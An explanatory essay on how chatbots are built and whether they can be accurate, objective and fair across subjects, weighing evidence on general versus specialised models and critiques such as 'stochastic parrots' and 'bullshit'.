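# Whether Chatbots Can Be Accurate, Objective and Fair on Every Subject

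## How chatbots produce answers, and what accuracy, objectivity and fairness mean

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Early chatbots worked from scripts. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966, picked keywords out of what people typed and assembled replies from stock phrases. Its range was tiny, and Weizenbaum could have read all of its phrases in advance. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots*, trace the history of chatbots from these early programs to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022 and which composes new text on almost any subject. They rate bias as low in scripted chatbots and high in the newer ones, largely because nobody writes the newer chatbots' replies in advance.

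Today's chatbots are built on language models, programs that write by using what they have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers train these models further to hold conversations, and often add web search. The best-known chatbots are ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which their makers offer as assistants for any question.

Whether people can rely on a chatbot's answers depends on where the answers come from and on what relying on them means, which differs between a melting point and the merits of a government's policy. Suppose a user asks, "Was this tax cut good for the economy?", about a national law from two years ago.

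### Pretraining

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer collects an enormous amount of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The value of −log p is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

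That quantity does not measure truth. If thousands of columnists have written that a tax cut "paid for itself", then "itself" becomes a likely word after "paid for", even if the treasury's accounts show otherwise. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) states more generally that patterns common in the data become common in the output, and rare ones stay rare.

This stage produces the base model, which contains nearly all the raw material for the tax answer, including the name of the law, the vocabulary of economists and the standard arguments of both sides. But it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the user's question, a base model may well continue with four more exam questions or an angry editorial, because such sentences are often followed by text like that on the web.

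Olmo 3, a model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gives the best view of what goes into a base model because the institute published all of its training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the pretraining mix contains about 6 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web, make up 76% of the mix, academic PDFs nearly 14% and computer code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

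The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, garbled text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality. In one of the team's illustrations, the worst 40% of pages on a topic are dropped and the best 5% are included seven times. The classifier had learned from collections of chat transcripts, instructions and forum explanations, so its quality score measures how much a page resembles a helpful explanation. A fluent but mistaken explanation of tax policy could score very well.

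The team also chose the balance of topics. It trained many small models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of tests, and ended with a far larger share of science and software than the web has. Politics is a small part of such datasets in any case. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled several open pretraining sets, leaving out code and mathematics, and classified about one document in twenty as leaning left or right.

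Commercial developers use the same kinds of material but mostly keep the proportions private. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for programming work, lists web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, and gives a total of 29 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. Olmo 3 is therefore a fair guide to the kinds of data used to train a commercial chatbot, though not to the amounts.

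### Post-training, hidden instructions and search

Post-training trains the base model to answer requests. For Olmo 3, it has three main steps. First, the model trains on example requests paired with good replies. Next, preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same request and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

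People influence a chatbot's training at several points. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to choose between replies, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also lists paid contractors and the conversations of users who have opted in. Written rules influence training too, as Anthropic aims its post-training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

For the tax question, this stage largely determines the form of the answer, including whether it opens with a verdict or with "economists disagree", how long it is, and whether it mentions the deficit unprompted. If the raters tend to prefer a cautious survey of views, the chatbot will tend to write one. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 study by Eloundou, Beutel and other OpenAI researchers, compares a model's replies to the query "What is 44:4" before and after reinforcement learning.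 Before the training, the model gave a user called Melissa a ratio of adults to infants, and gave one called Anthony something about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from one or two replies, but across four models and a range of tasks they measured gender bias roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after this training than before it.

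The model receives a system prompt before the user's question. This is a set of instructions from the developer that the user normally doesn't see. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5. The passage describes a dispute over export controls that arose after the model's training data ended. It instructs the model to treat the dispute like other current political topics, giving a "fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions", and to look for newer information when it can search. Such an instruction could by itself change an answer from "yes, on balance" to a summary of the debate.

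Search, or retrieval, adds documents to the model's input. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the surrounding software adds their text to the instructions and the question. The model then continues from all of this text. The tax answer can now include last month's budget figures, but it also depends on which pages the search engine ranked highest. Because the software usually draws each token at random according to its probability, a second user with the same question may get a somewhat different reply.

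### What the training data lack

A model's training data, meaning everything it learns from in pretraining and post-training, have gaps. Anthropic's crawler, the program that collects web pages, doesn't access pages that require a password or sign-in. Much newspaper reporting requires a login, and a finance ministry's internal forecasts were never on the web. Some of this material may reach a model through licences and private datasets.

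Coverage is uneven even where text exists. A tax cut in the United States generates a great deal of commentary in English, while one in Malawi generates only a few reports. Some of those reports are in Chichewa, and a filter like Olmo 3's would discard them. Anthropic states that Claude's output varies in quality by language. Barolo expects unreliable answers and confident inventions wherever the data contain little about a subject.

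Chatbots also have a knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic documented on September 1, 2026, has a cutoff of June 2026, so the lag can now be short. A single date can mislead because parts of the training data can end at different times. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia stops in March 2023. Cutoffs are a bigger problem for tax policy than for most subjects. Commentators publish their predictions in the month a law passes, but evidence of its effects takes years to appear, so a model's training data may include thousands of predictions and hardly any results.

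Repeated errors are harder to filter than repeated text. Olmo 3's deduplication procedure removes exact copies, near-copies and long identical passages. But if two hundred sites make the same false claim in different words, the procedure cannot detect the repetition, and each version counts as another independent example in training.

Outsiders can check little of this for the chatbots that most people use. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documents for 41 releases of models that anyone can download, which are the more open part of the field. Only two releases disclosed the mix of languages in their data in enough detail to meet the audit's criteria, only three did so for the mix of subjects, and none met the criterion for outside access to the data. In 24 comparisons between a newer release and its predecessor in the same model family, the disclosure score fell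 11 times and rose 6 times. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies, shows the average falling from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, though part of that drop may come from new criteria and newly added companies. Training data was among the most opaque areas.

Disclosure laws have so far produced mostly general descriptions of training data. California now requires developers to describe their training data, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, contributions from users and trainers, and synthetic data. The European Union requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) writes that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". *Enforcement day is here! 39 public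 summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, no provider had listed the specific websites it crawls. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, counts 80 published summaries and lists 46 models that seem to lack one. It gives the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. So a researcher who finds a lopsided answer about the tax cut generally can't look up whether the training data were lopsided too.

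### Accuracy

An answer is accurate to the extent that its statements are true. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. A reply about a tax cut may contain thirty separate claims, so accuracy is usually the proportion of claims that are true.

Accuracy also has to cover what happens when the model has no good basis for an answer. Declining to answer, or replying "I don't know", is called abstention. One chatbot might answer all of a hundred questions, getting 70 right and 30 wrong, while another gets 65 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 25. The first gives more correct answers, but anyone who acts on its answers will go wrong three times as often. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, showed a mild version of this trade-off. On factual questions without search, it abstained less than the earlier Mythos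 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

A chatbot is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true, and the same holds at every other confidence level. A calibrated chatbot can still often be wrong, but its users know when to check. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that learns from incomplete data will inevitably make some errors, which makes accurate expressions of doubt more valuable.

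### Objectivity

People use "objective" for two qualities. The first is factual objectivity, which means agreeing with the facts no matter who is asking. If a law cut the top tax rate by three points, supporters and opponents of the government should both be given that figure. The second is neutrality, which means not taking sides where the facts do not decide the question.

Answering the tax question requires both. The law's changes are a matter of record. Whether it was *good* depends on how much growth would justify a larger deficit or a wider gap between rich and poor, which statistics can't settle. The question of what the law caused falls between these two. To answer it, economists must compare the actual economy with one in which the law never passed. Nobody has observed that economy, so they have to estimate the effects, and their estimates differ. Being neutral by splitting the difference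 is a mistake here if most of the good studies point one way. An objective answer would include the range of estimates and explain which of them the better evidence supports.

The boundaries between these layers are blurry. Ceron and colleagues, who had to sort documents into political and neutral ones, observe that a text describing a country's tax system may be purely informative, but becomes political if its focus shifts slightly towards the system's inefficiencies. Researchers disagree about how to define neutrality and how to measure it.

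A reply can be accurate and still slanted, meaning that its content, tone or choice of sources consistently favors one side. For example, a chatbot might write, "In the year after the tax cut, employment rose by 200,000 and business investment grew." Both claims may be true, but if employment had been rising just as fast before the law, and the deficit then doubled, the reply includes only the facts that one side would want readers to know. Checking each sentence for accuracy won't reveal this slant.

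Giving both sides equal weight can mislead readers. If the treasury's accounts show that revenue from a tax fell the next year, the sentence "Supporters report that revenue from the tax rose the next year, while critics report that it fell" presents a settled matter as an open one.

### Fairness

Fairness to the *views* described means stating each position in a form that its own supporters would accept, with its best arguments. One common test is even-handedness. If one user asks for an essay in favour of a tax cut and another asks for one against it, both should get the same effort and quality.

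A chatbot's answer can be unfair to the *people* it describes, even though they take no part in the conversation. For example, an explanation of who gained from the tax cut is unfair to people on benefits if it portrays them as idlers. Most earlier research on fair algorithms dealt with programs that rank people for loans, jobs or prison sentences, where the stakes are higher. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness in these rankings third-person fairness.

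Their own subject is first-person fairness, which is fairness to the people *asking*. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and the researchers replayed the same requests under different names. One request was for simple projects in "ECE", an abbreviation that can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. The mix of replies shifted with the name, and the researchers count it as a possible harmful stereotype when a woman gets the education projects and a man the engineering ones. Either list may be perfectly sound. For a woman who studies engineering, the education list is still a wrong answer, and she may never learn that a man with the same question got the right one. (The effect was fickle: changing "5" to "some" in the request made the difference between the names vanish.)

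Treating every user identically isn't obviously the remedy. Eloundou and colleagues give arguments on both sides. A name is poor evidence of anyone's sex or background, which is a reason to ignore it, but an answer that fits the person will sometimes be more useful. A pensioner and a shop owner who each ask what the tax cut means for them should get different replies, but they should get the same reply if they ask whether it raised growth.

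## The case for one assistant that answers on every subject

OpenAI sells the same assistant to the pensioner, the shop owner, doctors and physicists. The idea that one model could serve them all is fairly new. Until about 2020, developers usually took a language model and retrained it for each job, such as translating or sorting reviews, with thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers instead tried a single model, GPT-3, on many tasks. They left its internal numbers unchanged after pretraining and described each task in text, sometimes with a few worked examples. GPT-3 came close to the best specially trained systems on some tests and struggled on others.

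### What the companies promise

By 2025 the companies were advertising the breadth of their assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promises "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and elsewhere OpenAI likens the model to "a team of experts on call for whatever you want to know". Fortune (2025) quotes another of its slogans, "the best answer, every time". According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that GPT-3 felt to him like a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like a PhD-level expert "in any topic". Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* describes a Gemini that can "plan and take action on your behalf, across any device", a promise more about carrying out tasks than about knowledge.

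OpenAI's detailed claims are more modest. In an internal test of work from over 40 occupations, including law and engineering, the company rated GPT-5 as comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases and worse in the rest. It also writes that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional".

Even without the slogans, the case for a general assistant holds if one broad model does better on most subjects than the alternatives people actually have, and if it keeps improving.

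### Whether skill carries over between subjects

Most of the skills needed to answer a question well apply across subjects. To answer a tax question, a model may have to read a statute, handle percentages, notice that two studies cover different years, and keep track of who claimed what. A question about a drug trial requires nearly the same skills. A model trained on every subject can learn them wherever the text offers the most practice, then use them on subjects with little text. It gets far more practice than a model trained only on tax documents.

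In an interview with Scientific American, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI discussed how a system that writes complex proofs could help lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises an experiment called Medprompt, which used a general model with no extra medical training. For each question, the experimenters gave the model similar questions with solutions, had it write out its reasoning, and combined several attempts with the answer options in different orders. The model matched or beat specially trained medical models on standard tests. But a general model's pretraining data include plenty of medical text, so it may have learned its medicine from that, as a specialist model does, and carried over little from law or chemistry. To test whether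 other subjects helped, researchers would have to train matched models with and without whole subjects.

### General and specialised models in medicine

Defenders of a single general assistant can point to results. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* describes an old belief that models trained on one field's text "invariably outperform" general ones. Results from tasks like sorting financial text and spotting biomedical terms supported that belief. Researchers have tested it most in medicine.

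*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models about one five-hundredth the size of GPT-3 clearly beat general models given only instructions and examples. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 beat every other language model on every dataset, including medical models. It still trailed the best purpose-built systems on some narrow tasks. At identifying disease names, for example, it scored 71.3 out of 100, while the best system scored 90.0. By 2025, medical models had no overall advantage in *BRIDGE*, a comparison of 95 models on real clinical text, and the best of them ranked 14th.

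*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, compared general models with specialised commercial assistants for doctors. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini got 97.4% right, while the specialised tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate got 89.6% and 88.4%. The gap was much wider in open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

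In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee of this study's first version accepted that general models may well score highly on standard tests, but wrote that "fundamental flaws" undermined the conclusions.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, then got the opposite result. They asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, without telling them which system wrote each answer. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on every measure. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21 points below its share of losses.

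There are reasons to discount this result too. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, the company emailed the surveys, and about half the graders had accounts with it. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among graders without accounts. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. But OpenEvidence also led, by a smaller margin, on questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI created.

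The dispute weakens the case for a general model less than it first seems, because the specialised tools are no longer narrow programs. OpenEvidence is a language model with extra training on medical literature, and *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes another product, Doctorina, as a "clinical scaffold" around existing language models. In *Medmarks* (2026), medical training usually improved general models, and the researchers expect it to improve the best ones further. So the evidence favours a broad model as the foundation, but not using it unchanged in every field.

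### Physics and mathematics

Defenders also point out that general models keep getting good at subjects they once handled badly. Theoretical physics is a recent example. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day without AI, and people in neighbouring specialties much longer. The specialists mostly adapted problems from their own recent papers, changing them enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Each answer was a number or a short list of numbers that the team could check.

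OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 problems right at an average cost of about $2.30. The team first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's. The problems range from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and the researchers doubt that any living physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

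Progress is clearly fast, but hard to measure. In the spring of 2026 the top score on CritPt, another set of research-level physics problems, was 31.4%, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*. Chandra and colleagues consider their own problems more advanced on average, and cite doubts about how accurately some physics tests grade answers.

The team ran each model once and graded only final answers. As *PHYRD* (2026) points out, a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. Some of the experts had used AI to work out their solutions, so the team can't rule out leaks. The result also doesn't extend to every general model, since Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems and the open model GLM 5.3 solved 21.

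Astra's score of 46 without web search may be the most revealing figure. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, which the models could no longer look up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This weakens the argument from transfer, since Astra's breadth in physics seems to come partly from training on nearly everything physicists publish, and few other subjects have such a complete written record.

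Language models have improved even more at mathematics. The post *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* recalls that, not long ago, people mocked them for failing at it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each of which solved or substantially advanced a long-standing open problem. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate.

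The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which computers can check each step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how they confirmed the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools showed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

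Claude did this over months of repeated work under an expert's guidance, not alone in answer to a question, according to accounts collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

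### Questions that cross fields, and the help people otherwise have

A warehouse worker with a numb hand may have a medical problem, an employment claim and an insurance deadline, and may not know which to ask about first. A tool for any one of these fields will miss the others. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, by the developers of the medical model MedGemma, notes that many medical models do poorly on non-medical tasks that may be tied to medical ones. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on planning a patient's care, while leading general models reached about 96% on open-ended tasks of this kind.

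This argument supports one *assistant* more than one model. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that sends each question to a quick model or a slower reasoning one, and a router could also send the worker's medical question to a medical model. Specialised models can be much cheaper to run. The smallest MedGemma cost one five-hundredth as much as the most expensive model in its comparison.

Defenders also argue that a chatbot's imperfect answers should be compared with the help people would otherwise get. The pensioner who wants to understand a tax cut probably has no accountant, and would otherwise ask a neighbour, try a search engine or give up. Experts also make mistakes, as the physicists found when they rechecked their solutions. For health, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a partner that helps people understand results and prepare questions for their limited time with a doctor.

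This standard is reasonable, but applying it requires evidence about what happens to people who use chatbots, which test scores don't provide. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports a lack of real-world data on whether either kind of AI tool improves patients' health, even though more than 80% of physicians use AI in their work. The answer will also vary from person to person. Someone with no other help has the most to gain from a chatbot that is usually right, but is also the least likely to notice its mistakes.

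### From checkable problems to contested ones

After OpenAI's ten results in August, the policy writer Dean Ball remarked that everyone will soon be able to use the model behind these breakthroughs "for every problem they face in life", as Zvi quotes him in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Many people draw the same conclusion. Ball is right that everyone will have access to the model, but that doesn't show it will be as good at those other problems.

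The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, calls it a fallacy of composition to infer from a model's success in mathematics that it will succeed in every subject. His main reason is that in mathematics and programming, software can check answers and generate endless new problems with known solutions, so a developer can reward a model during training for being right. Nobody can check a military strategy this way, or much of the tax question. For these, the reward has to come from human raters or another model, and a persuasive answer may score as well as a correct one.

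Some of the doubts in Marcus's essay have not lasted. He quotes the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who thought it "quite safe to say" that no AI system could translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. A Lean version of the Riemann proof, which draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, appeared about three months later. Astra's physics calculations also count somewhat against a strict version of Marcus's view, since they had no proof checker, though they did have definite answers. The one problem that every model failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and it was worded so loosely that a solver had to bend the rules a little. One problem proves nothing, but this was the least clearly specified of the fifty, and contested questions are usually far less clearly specified.

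Finding a proof also differs from answering a question because a checker throws out the failed attempts, so a search can fail a thousand times and succeed once. Davis asked how many problems OpenAI had tried before it announced ten successes, but even a low success rate wouldn't make the ten proofs less correct. The tax question has no such checker, so the user gets whatever the model writes first. *TheoPhysEval* counted every problem, which makes it better evidence about everyday reliability than the Riemann hypothesis. But Astra ran at its highest reasoning setting in that test and could take up to eight hours on most problems. An ordinary user may get much less. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT switched people to a smaller model once they reached their usage limit.

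A model that can follow a difficult calculation can probably also spot a weak comparison in an economics paper, so strength in mathematics is some reason to trust it on what the tax law caused. But whether the law was good is partly a matter of values, and mathematical skill is no reason to trust the model's verdict on that.

A model asked about a tax cut in Malawi may have little to reason from. One of the physics problems, which called for a four-dimensional version of a published five-dimensional calculation, shows how that can go wrong. With web search on, Gemini and GLM found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. A chatbot that can draw on a hundred studies of American tax cuts but none of Malawian ones could likewise apply the American findings to Malawi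 unchanged, and the person asking would usually have no way to notice.

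## The case that general chatbots are unreliable and slanted by nature

If a chatbot applies American findings to a tax cut in Malawi, its developer can hope to correct the mistake in the next version. Some critics think the problem comes from features that every general chatbot shares. Such a chatbot has no defined job, it learns from text to which some people contributed far more than others, and its basic training rewards likely words whether or not they are true. Each feature is the basis of a separate argument, so one argument can fail without refuting the others.

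### A helper with no defined job

In *ChatGPT and Google Gemini Are Both Doomed*, the journalist John Herrman argues that people who disagree about what a chatbot's job is can't agree on whether it does that job well. New York Magazine's Intelligencer published the essay in 2024, just after Gemini's pictures of people had embarrassed Google. Herrman borrows the term "unscoped" from the linguist Emily Bender, who applies it to such chatbots because nobody developed them for an agreed purpose. Some users treat Gemini as a search engine, others as a writing tool, an obedient assistant or a moral authority.

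Herrman's other premise is that people who dislike what a chatbot says will blame the company behind it. Google could blame the web when Search turned up an objectionable page, but a chatbot's sentences look like Google's own. The company responds by making the chatbot more guarded. Herrman expected this to continue even as the models improved, until a chatbot for everyone became "a chatbot for nobody and nothing".

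In his view, tools with one job avoid most of this. People know what a customer-service bot is for and don't mind if it refuses to discuss Hitler. He says only that questions about bias and ideology "at least feel less salient" in such tools.

The essay has proved a poor forecast. The blogger Sippey called its headline "overblown" in March 2024, though he agreed that Herrman was right to look at what job people want a chatbot to do. Herrman cited medical advice as something ChatGPT refused to give, but by 2025 OpenAI was promoting ChatGPT as a partner for understanding medical results. He was more accurate about politics, since the hidden instruction for Claude Opus 5 to describe a current dispute without offering opinions is much like the institutional caution he described.

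The reasoning also has a gap. A chatbot may have no defined job, but a user's request often sets a clear standard for the answer, as when someone asks for a melting point or a sonnet. The argument applies only to questions where users disagree about what a good answer would be, such as "Was this tax cut good for the economy?", and narrow tools are little help with those. A tax office's chatbot could explain which form to file and decline to judge the law. Few people would object, but the user's question would go unanswered. If somebody built a tool only to judge tax cuts, people would argue about its bias just as they do about ChatGPT's.

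### More text without more viewpoints

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) dispute the assumption that a dataset as large as the web must represent everyone. They argue that some groups become less well represented at every stage, from the writing of the text to the finished training set. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

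Chatbots learn largely from online text, and young people and people in rich countries are overrepresented online. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Harassment also drives some people away. Bender and colleagues cite research finding that Twitter suspended the accounts of people who received death threats but not the accounts of the senders.

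Crawlers follow links, so they are less likely to find blogs that few sites link to, and some older people prefer such blogs for discussing age discrimination. Developers then filter what the crawlers collect. For GPT-3, OpenAI favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and the pages Reddit users had shared. The makers of another large dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. The list included "twink", so the filter probably removed pages from gay communities along with the pornography.

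Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose a fifth of a country holds some view, and their text is half as likely as everyone else's to get through each of three stages. Their relative weight falls to one eighth, and their share of the finished dataset is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.8), or about 3%. Collecting ten times as much text in the same way would not change that share.

But 3% of a very large dataset is still a lot of text. Of Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens, it would be 180 billion. A model trained on that much could probably state the minority's case well if a user asked for it. More data therefore helps a model present a view on request, but doesn't make the view come up more often unasked. A lopsided dataset matters most when someone asks an open question about the tax cut, because they get the model's default answer.

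Developers can also change the default in post-training, so the data alone do not determine how a chatbot answers. The OpenAI researchers who replayed requests under different names measured far less gender bias after reinforcement learning than before it. But post-training may replace a slant with the developer's own instead of removing it.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring writers' views from their demographics. Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the population, but their figures are mostly about age, sex and internet access, which can't establish that. For example, two thirds of Reddit's American users were men, but that doesn't show which way the pages they shared lean on taxes. Someone would have to classify the documents to find out, as Ceron and colleagues later did for politics.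 Bender and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured what else GPT-3's filter removed.

Its description of the process still fits how Olmo 3's developers filtered their web pages. Bender and colleagues also recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could document. The industry instead collected more than it could document, and outsiders still can't inspect most commercial training data.

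"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was wrong about how quickly models would go out of date. The paper doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up with social movements, and warned of "value-lock", in which models preserve older attitudes. With Claude Fable 5.1, the lag between knowledge cutoff and release had shrunk to a few months. A recent cutoff doesn't entirely remove the risk of value-lock, because a few months of new writing add little to decades of old text.

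### Prediction without a stake in truth

The argument about knowledge began as a reply to Google researchers who had proposed replacing lists of search results with a language model that would answer as an expert does. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) argued that a language pairs words with meanings, and that a model in training receives only the words. Someone who already knows a language can recover the meaning of a text, but a program that has never had access to meanings can't learn the pairing, because its data don't contain it. When such a program gets a sum right, they said, it has merely put together suitable strings from its training data. They called the hope of teaching it to reason about arithmetic or time a "category error".

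Shah and Bender also have an objection that would apply even if chatbots' answers were right. People who search also compare sources, find out who wrote something and why, and sometimes discover that they asked the wrong question. A number is enough to answer "How tall is Mount Fuji?", but a hiker who asks how to prepare for the climb may need to explore different sources. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) gives an example from Bender's life. After a search, a friend of hers waited a long time on the phone for a nurse who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. A person might have asked about the plan first, and a page of links would have shown that there were several. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender repeat the warning that the field is adopting language models for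 search without studying enough how people will use them.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter ignores it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, with no idea whether they do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, whose argument Fisher examines, apply the term to ChatGPT. They argue that a program without any attitudes has no concern for truth, so its output is at least "soft" bullshit, which is produced without any intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims.

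Fisher points out that if ChatGPT has no attitudes, it may not count as a speaker at all, just as stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" aren't greeting anyone. Fisher therefore bases the definition on a model's procedure instead of its attitudes. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a factual question with content that it hasn't assessed for truth. This definition covers plain next-word prediction, but not a chatbot that checks its draft against reference texts or one that uses a program to calculate the distance between two cities.

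In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT produced a story set in the summer of 1992, in which the prime minister climbed out soaked and smiling. In November, ChatGPT answered the same request by saying there was no record of the event, but other users continued to get invented stories. Fisher also accepts that a chatbot may check its answers badly. By this definition, a chatbot that relies on a bad website is no longer bullshitting, but it may be just as wrong as before. Fisher's reply answers the charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth, but it leaves open how often their answers are true.

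Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) try to study the charge with statistical text analysis in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*. Such methods may well identify a style of writing, but style doesn't determine whether a statement is true, because "revenue rose by 3%" and "revenue fell by 3%" are in the same style and at most one of them is true.

The part of the argument about arithmetic no longer holds. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the unpublished physics problems that Chandra and colleagues set it, and Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in November 2026. Neither result could have been retrieved from the training data. Shah and Bender could reply that mathematics is unusually well suited to a program that only has symbols. A proof is correct if each line follows from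 earlier ones by the rules, whereas a statement about tax revenue is correct only if it matches what the treasury collected.

Even this version of the objection needs amending. As Fisher notes, texts often agree because they describe the same world, so the most likely words after "the capital of France is" are also the true ones. Training also now goes beyond prediction. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model the kind of signal that Shah and Bender thought it lacked. Much of the tax question can't be checked that way, and the objection still largely holds for those parts.

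A common retort to the sceptics is that people are stochastic parrots too. Bender (2024) calls this dehumanising, because those who make the argument know they have agency when they speak, yet cast doubt on whether the person they are talking to has it. She may well be right about people, but that makes little difference to someone who wants to know whether a revenue figure is correct.

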